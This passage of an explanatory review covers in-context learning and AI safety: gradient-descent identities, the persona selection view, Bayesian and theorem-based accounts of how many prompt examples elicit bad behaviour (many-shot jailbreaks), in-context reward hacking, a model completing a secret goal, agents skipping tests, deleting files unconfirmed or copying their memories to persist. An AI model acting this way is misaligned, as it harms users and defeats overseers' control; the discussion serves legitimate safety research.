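The change has rank one, the simplest form a non-zero change to a matrix can take. It affects only the part of an input that lies along the direction of $A(x)$. In blocks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, the result also includes a change to a vector of parameters. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theory to every position in the sequence, to later blocks and to layer normalisation, a standard transformer component. Innocenti and Achour tested the extension on simple regression tasks.

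As Dherin and colleagues make clear, the identity does not prove that every context trains the model a little. The model never computes $\Delta W$; it processes the context in the ordinary way and gets the same output that the changed weights would give without the context. The change also depends on the current token $x$, so in general no single edit to the weights can replace the context exactly for every token. The researchers found a fixed edit that worked approximately for many tokens, but only in a one-layer transformer trained on regression.

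The identity also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. An untrained network cannot be running a learned optimization algorithm, so the identity alone is not evidence of one.

Dherin and colleagues go on to write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. As they point out, one can do this with any sequence of changes. To add an arbitrary matrix $G$ to $W$ in a step of size $h$, choose the loss

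$$L(W)=-\frac{1}{h}\operatorname{trace}(G^{\top}W).$$

The objective's gradient is $-G/h$, so one step of gradient descent with step size $h$ adds exactly $G$. Anyone can construct such an objective afterwards for any behaviour, so it explains very little. Hubinger and colleagues similarly noted that one can always assign a bottle cap the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

The paper's experiments are better evidence for learned optimization than the identity is. On regression tasks, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples and reduced the error similarly. The networks were again small and had been trained on regression.

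### Whether language models do the same

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results like these are weak evidence about language models trained on ordinary text. Some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent, but pretraining does not necessarily produce them.

Critics give several reasons to doubt this view. The construction that lets a single layer perform a step of gradient descent would, at the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, require over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. The real model's matrices have far fewer zeros. The construction also multiplies by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and it is not clear how a model would adjust this factor when a prompt contains more examples. In GPT-J, another language model, the ability to learn in context stayed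 roughly constant during part of training while the weights kept changing, so it cannot depend on one exact setting of the weights.

Shen and colleagues' most direct argument is that the order of examples affects in-context learning differently from gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so shuffling them makes no difference, but language models often give different answers when the examples in the prompt are reordered. They tested LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples and found that the prompted model was more sensitive to order than fine-tuned copies, even when the fine-tuning used methods that process examples one at a time.

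They also compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed the model's predictions. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in its prompt, fine-tuned copies on the same examples, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. A prompted model and a fine-tuned copy shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted models given the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also worse at learning from so few examples. On the news task, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, comparable to what prompting achieved with far fewer.

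This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against learned optimization in general, because a model could update a small set of internal quantities by a different rule, and Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network where this might happen. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis" and suggested that the model may recognise a task from its examples and use what it has already learned, which would make in-context learning more like selection than optimization.

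### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, comes closer to the claim about outcomes, because rewards usually depend on what an action brings about. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train networks with an internal memory on families of related tasks. In one family, the network had to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds. After the researchers froze the weights, the network still learned which machine paid better in each new pair, because training had produced a second reinforcement-learning algorithm that ran in the network's memory.

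Alignment researchers began arguing about this work in 2020, after Adam Scholl wrote about it on the forum LessWrong. Botvinick had said in an interview that such learning arises whenever reinforcement learning trains a system with memory on a series of related tasks. If so, learned algorithms might be hard to avoid. Critics replied that the result was unsurprising, because the researchers had given the network a memory and rewarded it for learning within each task.

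Researchers also disagreed about whether the network was an optimizer in the 2019 sense. A network could do well on the slot machines with a rule such as "stay with a machine that pays, and switch when it stops". That rule responds to reward without searching through possible plans. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposed separating search, which compares options before acting, from control, which steers by feedback as a thermostat does. A controller can still pursue the wrong target, so the absence of search would not make a learned algorithm safe.

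More recent work tests whether language models can do reinforcement learning in context. Early results were poor. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave several models slot-machine problems. Only GPT-4 explored the options well, and only when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and software summarised its past results. The finding may not hold for newer models.

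In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song and colleagues gave language models a numerical score after each attempt at a task and put all earlier attempts and scores back into the context. Answers to tasks including arithmetic puzzles and creative writing improved as the context grew. This shows that models can use scores, but not whether they run an optimization algorithm, because a model could also improve by imitating the attempts that scored well.

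In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple decision tasks and found internal signals that closely matched temporal-difference errors. These errors measure the gap between the reward a learner expected and what it got, and many reinforcement-learning algorithms use them to update their estimates. Interfering with the signals changed the model's estimates of the value of actions. This is some of the best evidence that a model trained on text can run something like a learning algorithm in context.

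Even so, a model can estimate reward without pursuing it. To predict text about a reward-seeking player, it must track what that player would find rewarding, but it need not share the player's goal. The reward in these experiments also came from a task in the prompt, so the results do not show that training had given the model a lasting goal of its own.

A lasting goal of this kind could recreate the problem of the red doors. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service agent with a score in its context that always reflects whether customers are satisfied. An agent that tries to satisfy customers and an agent that tries to raise the score would behave the same way in training. After release, a company replaces this score with a count of closed tickets. The score-raising agent could learn within a session to close tickets without solving anyone's problem, a form of in-context reward hacking.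 An agent that copied whatever had scored well earlier in the session might do the same, so the behaviour alone would not show which kind of agent the developer had trained.

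## The view that context only selects among behaviours the model already has

Some researchers think that in in-context learning, the context serves as evidence about which task, speaker or character the model is continuing. On their view, context shifts weight among dispositions formed in training and does not create new aims. For example, an AI customer-service agent that starts closing tickets without solving anyone's problem might not be optimizing anything. Its pretraining text describes many clerks who game their targets, and a context that rewards closed tickets may make such a clerk the most likely character to produce the next line.

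### The model as author and the assistant as character

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people with plans but have no plans of their own. janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. One model can write a villain's scheme and then the careless mistake that ruins it, because stories contain both. janus generalised this into the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which says that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to its own. The prompt strongly influences which agent appears.

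This account fits base models best. As janus noted, a base model never generates text during training, so training gives it no incentive to influence its own prompts. Reinforcement learning can create that incentive, because an agent's actions during training affect what it reads next.

The view needs a further step to cover chat assistants. In *Janus Simulators*, Scott Alexander credits nostalgebraist with the idea that ChatGPT is a GPT model simulating a character, the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) summarise a 2025 essay by nostalgebraist as arguing that post-training (all the training after pretraining, including safety training) leaves this character underspecified, and that patterns from the training data fill it in. *LLMs Roleplay Characters* makes a similar complaint, that most developers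 decided how the assistant should behave and left the base model to work out what kind of person behaves like that. If these accounts are right, much of the character is left for context to fill in.

The most developed version comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They claim no originality for the idea, but they state it precisely. *The Persona Selection Model* makes four claims:

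1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes hypotheses about what the assistant is like.
2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example raises the weight of the personas that would have produced it and lowers the weight of the others.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the context can still affect which version of the assistant appears.
4. The assistant's character is a key determinant of behaviour, so to predict what the system will do, one should ask what that character would do.

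Much of the evidence cited for this view concerns training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names probably lived at that time, though the names themselves don't imply a number of states. The evidence cited about context comes from work on models' internal activity, in which the same directions for traits such as sycophancy respond both to training and to examples in a prompt.

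Some of Marks and colleagues' findings fit this view less well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a probability question and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the coin landing on the side that leads to the probability question 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes roughly even odds. Because the text was the user's, a model that only simulates characters should not have favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the assistant's traits may leak into other text.

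They also blame a flawed simulation of the character for some oddities, such as a model that first denies and then affirms that 3 + 5 = 8. This explanation is plausible in each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

Marks and colleagues also do not claim that characters explain everything. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch characters until it finds one that the user likes. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that aim. This is close to the switching rule for slot machines, so in this case there is no difference between selection and learned control. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to give such mechanisms more opportunity to develop. They had not noticed their theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an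 impression and they report no measurements.

### How many examples it takes

If context is evidence, Bayes' rule gives the amount of context needed to change a model's behaviour. Let $D$ be an unwanted disposition, such as complying with every request, and let $e_1,\dots,e_n$ be examples in the prompt of an assistant doing so. If the examples are independent given the disposition, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{not }D\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid D)}{P(e_i\mid \text{not }D)}.$$

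The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which come from training. Each further factor is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an example is with the disposition than without it.

Suppose the prior odds of $D$ are one in a million and each example is twice as likely under $D$ as under the alternative. Then 20 examples bring the odds to about even, since $2^{20}$ is about 1.05 million. If safety training cuts the prior odds by a further factor of a thousand, reaching even odds takes only about 10 more examples, since $2^{10}$ is about a thousand.

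| Examples in the prompt | Probability of $D$, prior odds of one in a million | Probability of $D$, prior odds of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Testers who use empty contexts would record a thousandfold improvement. Someone writing a prompt would have to paste in ten more examples.

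The likelihood ratio matters much more than the prior. If each example were only 1.1 times as likely under $D$, it would take 145 examples to reach even odds from one in a million. If the ratio were 1, no number of examples would change the odds. Evidence can also lower the odds of $D$. A refusal that is half as likely under $D$ cancels one example that is twice as likely.

Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks, which use long lists of examples to get a model to comply with harmful requests, in these terms. The calculation is a simplification, though. It treats twenty copies of one example as twenty independent pieces of evidence, which they are not. It also implies that the order of the examples should make no difference, since a product is the same in any order. Shen and colleagues found that models are sensitive to order, which is evidence against this simple form of Bayes'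 rule as much as against gradient descent. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws to see how closely real models follow such a curve.

### Whether the opposite character takes over

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, used Bayesian reasoning to argue that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. In Nardo's example, a prompt presents a character called Bob who says he hates croissants. Bob may be sincere, or he may be a secret croissant lover living under a "breakfast tyranny". *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* gives clear definitions: a "luigi" has the trait honestly, and a "waluigi" only appears to have it. (The names come from rival characters in Nintendo's games.)

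Nardo gives two main reasons for the effect. First, texts that state a rule often go on to show people breaking it, so the rule itself is some evidence that it will be broken. Second, specifying a particular character takes a lot of information, but specifying the same character with one trait reversed takes very little more.

A bolder conjecture is that long conversations tend to end with the model playing the waluigi. A waluigi can condemn croissants while pretending to be the luigi, so such remarks barely help to tell the two characters apart. But a single statement of love for croissants permanently rules out the luigi.

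Bayes' rule does not support this conjecture for text that the model writes itself. Suppose the waluigi starts with a weight of 1% and gives a disloyal reply one time in ten, while the luigi is always loyal. Each loyal reply then lowers the waluigi's weight, which falls to about 0.12% after 20 of them. Measured from the start of a conversation that continues indefinitely, the chance of ever seeing a disloyal reply is 1%, the same as the waluigi's starting weight. If a model draws each reply from its own mixture of characters, the mixture stays the same on average. A steady shift in one direction requires outside text, such as a user's examples or a tool's results, or a model that departs from Bayes' rule.

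Nardo's evidence was a collection of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again. People share conversations that go wrong, so a collection like this would probably miss many that recovered. Fiction also has plenty of kind characters who are gruff, so a rude line doesn't necessarily rule out a kind character.

### A theorem about long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a non-zero probability. The popular version of the theorem leaves out these assumptions, although the result depends mostly on them.

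The theorem starts from a score between −1 and +1 for how well each sentence behaves, for example how polite it is. It then treats the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The proof needs three conditions:

- **The bad component has some weight.** With no prompt, $\alpha$ is greater than zero, however small.
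- **The bad component stays bad.** After every possible prompt, the expected score of its next sentence is at most some negative number $\gamma$.
- **The two components stay distinguishable.** In text drawn from $P_-$, each new sentence is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. The logarithm of the ratio averages more than a fixed number $\beta$, however much text has come before.

Under these conditions, for any small $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

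$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

The proof works the same way as the odds calculation. Each sentence of a prompt drawn from $P_-$ multiplies the odds of the bad component by roughly $e^{\beta}$. When those odds are large enough, the model behaves almost exactly like $P_-$. In the earlier example, each item doubled the odds, so $\beta$ was $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

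If a developer samples $k$ answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt an attacker needs also grows only logarithmically, by $(\log k)/\beta$ sentences. Choosing the best of a thousand answers therefore lengthens the prompt by no more than a thousandfold cut in $\alpha$ would. A fixed instruction to behave well is a stronger defence, because the required prompt length grows in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply more text in total.

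Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for behaviours such as agreeableness in models from Meta's LLaMA family. They put $\log(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives prompt lengths of about one to seven sentences. They also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, generated text with it, and fed that text to the original model. The original's behaviour turned bad after roughly three sentences, close to the length they had estimated. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

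One result from Wolf and colleagues resembles Nardo's claim. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger for the model trained on human feedback than for its base model. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer while making each example of it shift the odds more. In the odds calculation, a fivefold increase in $\beta$ turns a ratio of 2 into $2^5=32$. Six examples would then overcome prior odds of one in a billion, whereas odds of one in a million took 20 before. Wolf and colleagues present this effect of safety training as a conjecture, and their estimates depend on a fine-tuned stand-in for $P_-$, since nobody can extract the real component from a model.

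### Which assumptions real models may break

The condition that $\alpha$ is above zero excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives some probability to nearly every string. Requiring the bad component to stay bad excludes far more. For example, a model might misbehave at random in one answer out of a thousand, whatever its context. No prompt would make the misbehaviour more likely, just as a run of sixes does not make a fair die more likely to show another. Such a model has no consistently bad component, so the theorem does not apply to it. A real model could be partly like this for some failures, such as slips in arithmetic.

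Distinguishability may also fail, because the good component can learn from context too. After ten insults from a character in a story, even the good component would predict an eleventh. Insults then become nearly as probable under $P_+$ as under $P_-$, so further ones provide little evidence about which component is producing the text. Wolf and colleagues consider a version in which the gap between the components shrinks as the prompt grows, which changes the formula for the required prompt length.

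The scoring is also a simplification, because the theorem concerns the next sentence, and a model might begin an answer badly and then correct itself. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring whole paragraphs instead, which would change the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Finally, the theorem is about a model with fixed weights and no other safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers. The proof also shows only that a harmful prompt exists, not that a user doing ordinary work would write one by accident.

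### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

If context can only select among behaviours the model already has, the dispositions that might appear after release are already in the model, so developers can look for them before release and change them through training. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of well-behaved AI systems to the training text. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of benign AI to pretraining made the finished assistant behave better, and that adding descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. Marks and colleagues also expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, which researchers can search for because human writing is full of examples.

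One reading of this view is pessimistic, because suppressing a disposition does not remove it. For each thousandfold cut in the disposition's prior weight, a prompt writer needs only a fixed number of extra examples to bring it out. Wolf and colleagues observe that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, but they estimate that a few sentences are enough, and context windows hold far more than that.

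Completely removing a model's capacity for harmful behaviour would also make it less useful. A model that could not represent a con artist would be bad at spotting fraud and at writing novels. A disposition learned in training is not necessarily mild. If *Simulators* is right, a predictor can simulate a ruthless and competent agent as readily as a kind one.

Developers might also be able to weaken the effect of examples by training a model to treat a transcript pasted into a prompt as a document somebody else supplied. The transcript changes how the model is likely to behave only to the extent that the model treats it as evidence of how its own character behaves. A training method called inoculation prompting offers some support for this approach. Models trained to write insecure code often become broadly misaligned, but they do not when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.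 The outputs are the same, but they no longer imply a malicious author. It is less clear whether a similar lesson would hold against hundreds of examples in a prompt.

### Tasks the model is unlikely to have met

The best objection to the selection view is that models can learn tasks in context that were very unlikely to be in their training data. The random regression rules, WinoDict's invented words and the fictional legal system in CL-bench are all examples. The fictional system's precedents were not in the pretraining data, so a model could not have learned them there and merely selected them in context.

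Defenders can reply that the model selects a general skill, such as using a word according to its definition, and that the context supplies the details. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view much weaker, because "follow whatever rule the context gives" is also a general skill and is compatible with almost any behaviour.

The regression example from the previous view shows how far the two accounts can converge. Two steps of gradient descent on the points $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ moved the weight $w$ in the rule $y=wx$ from 0 to 1.5. Now consider a Bayesian learner that begins with every possible value of $w$, weighted by a bell curve around zero, and that expects some noise in the data. Its best estimate is

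$$w=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2+\lambda}=\frac{10}{5+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the bell curve. If $\lambda=5/3$, the estimate is again 1.5, and both learners predict 4.5 at $x=3$. The Bayesian learner selects from rules it had all along, while gradient descent optimizes, and their predictions are the same. When the stock of dispositions includes every possible rule, selecting one of them is a form of learning.

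This objection leaves open a narrower claim, that context can teach a model new facts and tasks but the aims it pursues still come from training. Even that claim needs qualifying. If a user asks an agent to fill a warehouse with blue crates, the agent's disposition to pursue the user's goal comes from training, but the goal itself comes from context. New facts can also redirect aims the model already has, as in Herd's example of an agent that comes to count some animals as people.

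The claim is most informative about aims that nobody requested. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, a standard goal for a rogue AI in stories about AI takeover. They find it very implausible that post-training rewarded that goal. The prompt established that there was a secret goal, but the goal itself seems to have come from fiction. This is a single example, which they chose as an illustration. If a model picked up from its context an aim that no character in its training text would plausibly have, and kept to it without any instruction, that would be strong evidence against their view.

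## The view that learning in context is easier to oversee than learning in weights

Some researchers see the visibility of in-context learning as a reason to prefer it to other ways of learning after release. They accept that a model's behaviour can change in use, but they think people can find and undo the change more easily if it is in text than if it is in the weights. For example, Marks and colleagues knew where the secret goal in Claude's reply had started because they had typed the beginning of the thought themselves.

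Suppose a coding agent saves a note that its user dislikes being asked for confirmation, and then starts deleting files without asking. Anyone who opens the notes can find and delete that line. If the agent had learned this through weight updates, there would be no such line to remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar comparison using document retrieval, where an operator can delete a harmful document.

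If a model has learned something only in the current context, ending the session removes it, without anyone having to find it first. This forgetting is a safeguard for someone who wants to oversee the model, although Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* treats it as a handicap.

Developers can also undo changes to weights by restoring an earlier copy, but this discards everything the model has learned since. Changing only one thing the model has learned is harder. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that writing a rule into a model's weights lowered its ability to follow unrelated prompts by 1 to 3 points, and its ability to follow a different rule given in the prompt by 18 points. The larger drop is a problem for oversight because an operator who wants to correct a model quickly will usually do so in the prompt.

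### Bounded and legible updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws two distinctions between updates, both of which are matters of degree. Updates are bounded if they limit how far an agent can drift from the version its developer tested, and unbounded otherwise. They are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and opaque if they can't.

Subramani and colleagues think all the risks they describe are much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque. If an agent re-ranked its values and wrote down the result, a monitor could find it in a text file. A filter could check both what users had shown the agent and what it had kept. If the agent's behaviour moved too far from that of the tested version, the developer could remove the memories.

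These distinctions do not exactly match the one between context and weights. A low-rank adapter, for example, is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. An operator can remove the adapter but cannot read it. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. The adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-4 adapter has 32,768 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$.

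| Where the lesson sits | Can people read it? | How can they remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The session's context | Yes | End the session |
| Notes in external memory | Yes | Delete the note |
| An adapter on frozen weights | Not directly | Detach the whole adapter |
| The model's main weights | Not directly | Restore an earlier copy |

Calling text "bounded" is slightly misleading. Wolf and colleagues estimated that a few sentences could make a model behave badly, so a short note might lead an agent to behave very differently from what its developer tested. Deleting the note would reverse the change, but the change could be large until then.

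### An assistant made from three examples

People can also use context to make a model behave well. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried to turn base models into assistants without further training. Their 1,011-token prompt contained general instructions and three questions with sample answers. One question asked for the best way to torture a friend who had stolen money. The sample answer comforted the user, explained the ethical problem and suggested alternatives.

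The researchers had GPT-4 and ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 5. On 200 harmful or provocative requests, Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 for safety with a bare template, 4.29 with the three examples, and 4.97 with eight. The version that Meta had trained on human feedback scored 5.00. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the three examples across six qualities, including helpfulness and safety, while its fine-tuned version averaged 4.44.

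Lin and colleagues explained this by comparing tuned models with their base models token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the tuned Llama 2 model's choice was also the base model's most probable token. The models differed mostly in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", and in refusals and safety warnings. This fits the selection view, since it suggests that tuning mainly brings out a way of speaking that the base model already had. It is weaker evidence that tuning does little for safety, because changing a few tokens can matter a great deal if one of them is the "cannot" at the start of a refusal.

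The result did not hold up well on a harder test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and each answer is graded out of 10. The base version of GPT-4 with the three-example prompt scored 7.96 on the first question and 5.04 on the follow-up, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

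The prompted models probably did badly on follow-up questions because every example in the prompt ended after one answer. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more single-turn examples helped with first questions, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30. Models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the same examples handled follow-ups better than the prompted ones.

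The token-sampling settings also accounted for part of the original success. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions, compared with 7.00 with the prompt. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, and all these models are now old, but the results still give a reason to doubt that good behaviour shown in a few examples will carry over to later turns.

### Written rules in the prompt

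More recent work mostly uses written rules, which are easier to inspect than examples because their purpose is written down. The rules can be long. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a document that defines harassment in over 300 lines. A classifying model reads the whole document for every conversation it labels.

A model can break a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of ten or twelve principles, some deliberately unusual, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. With the twelve-principle list in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku violated the principles 47.3% of the time, as graded by a stronger model. They then had the model score its own answer against each principle and, if any score fell below 3 out of 5, write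 a critique and a revision. This lowered the violation rate to 13.3%.

On the same list, GPT-4.1 mini's violations fell from 7.7% to 3.5%. The procedure used five times as many tokens, but it leaves a written record of why the model changed its answer. Bell and colleagues also replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a list of principles. The model became more combative but did not comply with the truly harmful requests, so its training still limited the effect of that text. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) combines the two approaches by training models to reason about whatever principles are in the prompt, so an operator can supply new ones later.

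*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against relying on rules in the prompt. It compared a summary of Claude's constitution in the prompt with small adapters trained on stories and advice that illustrate the constitution. On an automated test of several kinds of misalignment, the adapters reduced misalignment substantially, while the prompt had no significant effect. The prompt's protection against harmful requests also faded as more unrelated text followed it, until the model did worse than with no rules at all. The adapters' protection lasted, but they increased the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

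The models had at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones may follow a distant rule more reliably. The prompt did better than the adapters in tests where the model could leak embarrassing information. Still, the adapters worked better here, even though people can read only the prompt. The adapters do not learn after release, so a developer could test them in advance and use written rules for whatever needs to change later.

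Rules are also hard to word clearly, and two people can read the same rule and expect different behaviour from it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found contradictions and ambiguities in developers' published rules by comparing how twelve leading models responded when principles conflicted.

### A version history for memory

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) proposes controls for the text that agents store, similar to the version histories that let software developers see who changed a line of code and restore the old one. A system would record where each item came from and with whose permission, keep old versions of its memory and weights, test behaviour after updates, and support rollback and forgetting. Investigators should be able to trace a harmful decision to the document, tool result, note or model update behind it.

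Suppose an agent with 40 notes stops running tests before it publishes code. An investigator suspects note 17, which describes the tests as slow. Qiu defines a measure of what one item $i$ in a context $c$ contributes:

$$\Delta U_i=\mathbb{E}[U\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid c\setminus\{i\}],$$

where $U$ is the value of the outcome and $c\setminus\{i\}$ is the context with the item removed or replaced. Qiu uses the measure to work out how useful a piece of context is, but it could also help to find a fault. Let $U$ be 1 if the agent runs the tests and 0 if it doesn't. If it runs them in 60 of 100 trials with note 17 and in 95 of 100 without it, the estimated contribution is $-0.35$. Nobody has to retrain anything to find this out.

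The method is harder to apply when notes act together. Two notes could each be harmless alone but cause the problem together. Forty notes make 780 pairs and about a trillion subsets, so an investigator would have to test only a sample of them. Qiu suggests adding the items in different orders and averaging each item's contribution.

Deleting note 17 may not be enough either. If the agent read it before writing note 23, note 23 could contain the same lesson in other words. Recording which notes were in the context when the agent wrote each new one would show which later notes to check. Compaction creates a similar problem within a session, because the summary can carry over unwanted behaviour.

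Qiu also wants memory rollbacks and weight rollbacks to be separately auditable. If a company installs a new model in the same week that the agent writes note 17, restoring both old versions may fix the problem without revealing its cause. Testing all four combinations of old and new memory with old and new weights would separate the two possible causes. Rollback does nothing about code that the agent has already published. *Context Scaling* is a position paper without experiments, so how well these controls would work in practice is still unknown.

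### The cost of reading

Text is only useful for oversight if somebody reads it. A full context of 200,000 tokens holds about 133,000 words, at the ratio of words to tokens in Lin and colleagues' prompt. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about nine hours to read it, and 44 hours to read a million tokens. The 25 kilobytes of notes that Claude Code loads at the start of a session would take perhaps a quarter of an hour, and with a version history, a reader could check only the lines that had changed.

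*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that free-form memories can become outdated, repetitive or inconsistent as they grow, and that large collections are hard to audit. Its own approach stores what an agent learns as executable code. Companies can also have another model read the memories, but they have to rely on that model to pick out what matters.

Subramani and colleagues expect cost to affect testing too. Testing is more expensive when agents have realistic memories or are tested repeatedly during use. Some companies may test agents without memories and hope that the results carry over to agents with them. The researchers are cautiously optimistic that this would be enough for text-based agents whose updates are sufficiently bounded.

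### Whether the text reveals its effect

One commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is probably a better sign of its values than its outputs are. Whether that is true depends on how the agent uses its memories. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use them, with 13 models in 9 environments. The agents had full records of earlier successes and short lessons distilled from earlier attempts. The researchers altered each kind of memory and measured how the agents' performance changed.

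Removing the full records, or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks, made performance much worse on most tasks. Altering the lessons usually made little difference. In one system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered the success rate, but replacing their words with meaningless symbols had almost no effect. The agents seemed to benefit from having a block of text, whatever its content. Larger models showed the same pattern.

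This is a serious problem for anyone overseeing an agent by reading its notes. The short lessons are the easiest part of its memory to read, but they seem to affect its behaviour least. An overseer might delete an alarming note and change nothing, because the behaviour came from a long record that nobody had checked. But the experiments measured success at tasks such as web shopping and answering questions. A note about permission, such as "this user never wants to confirm deletions", might have more effect than a general tip about strategy.

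A note can also be wrong about the events it describes. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites earlier findings that grading errors can put false memories into an agent's notes, and warns that accidental successes can become lessons too. A person who reads "skipping the backup saves time" cannot tell from the note that the agent got lucky.

### Copies and the demand for memory

Text files are easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in its files, someone, or the agent itself, could start a second agent with the same files and a similar model, and the second agent would keep working if the originals were deleted. Subramani and colleagues generally favour text-based learning, but they acknowledge that it may be more dangerous than learning in weights in this respect, because an agent could copy what it had learned without stealing any weights. They are more worried about opaque memories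 that many agents share.

Starting every session with an empty memory is the simplest safeguard, but it removes much of what makes agents useful. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes memory as what turns a text generator into an adaptive agent, and names personal assistants and coding agents among the applications where it matters most. A user who has spent three months teaching an assistant how the office works won't want to start again because of one bad note. Deleting only that note would solve this problem, if investigators can find it.

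Demand for more capable agents could also push developers beyond text-based learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Subramani and colleagues quote, doubts that language models can invent whole new fields, but thinks they would have to keep updating their weights to do so. But Subramani and colleagues think text-based learning could plausibly automate most ordinary office work, which would leave companies with less reason to sell agents whose updates are opaque and unbounded.

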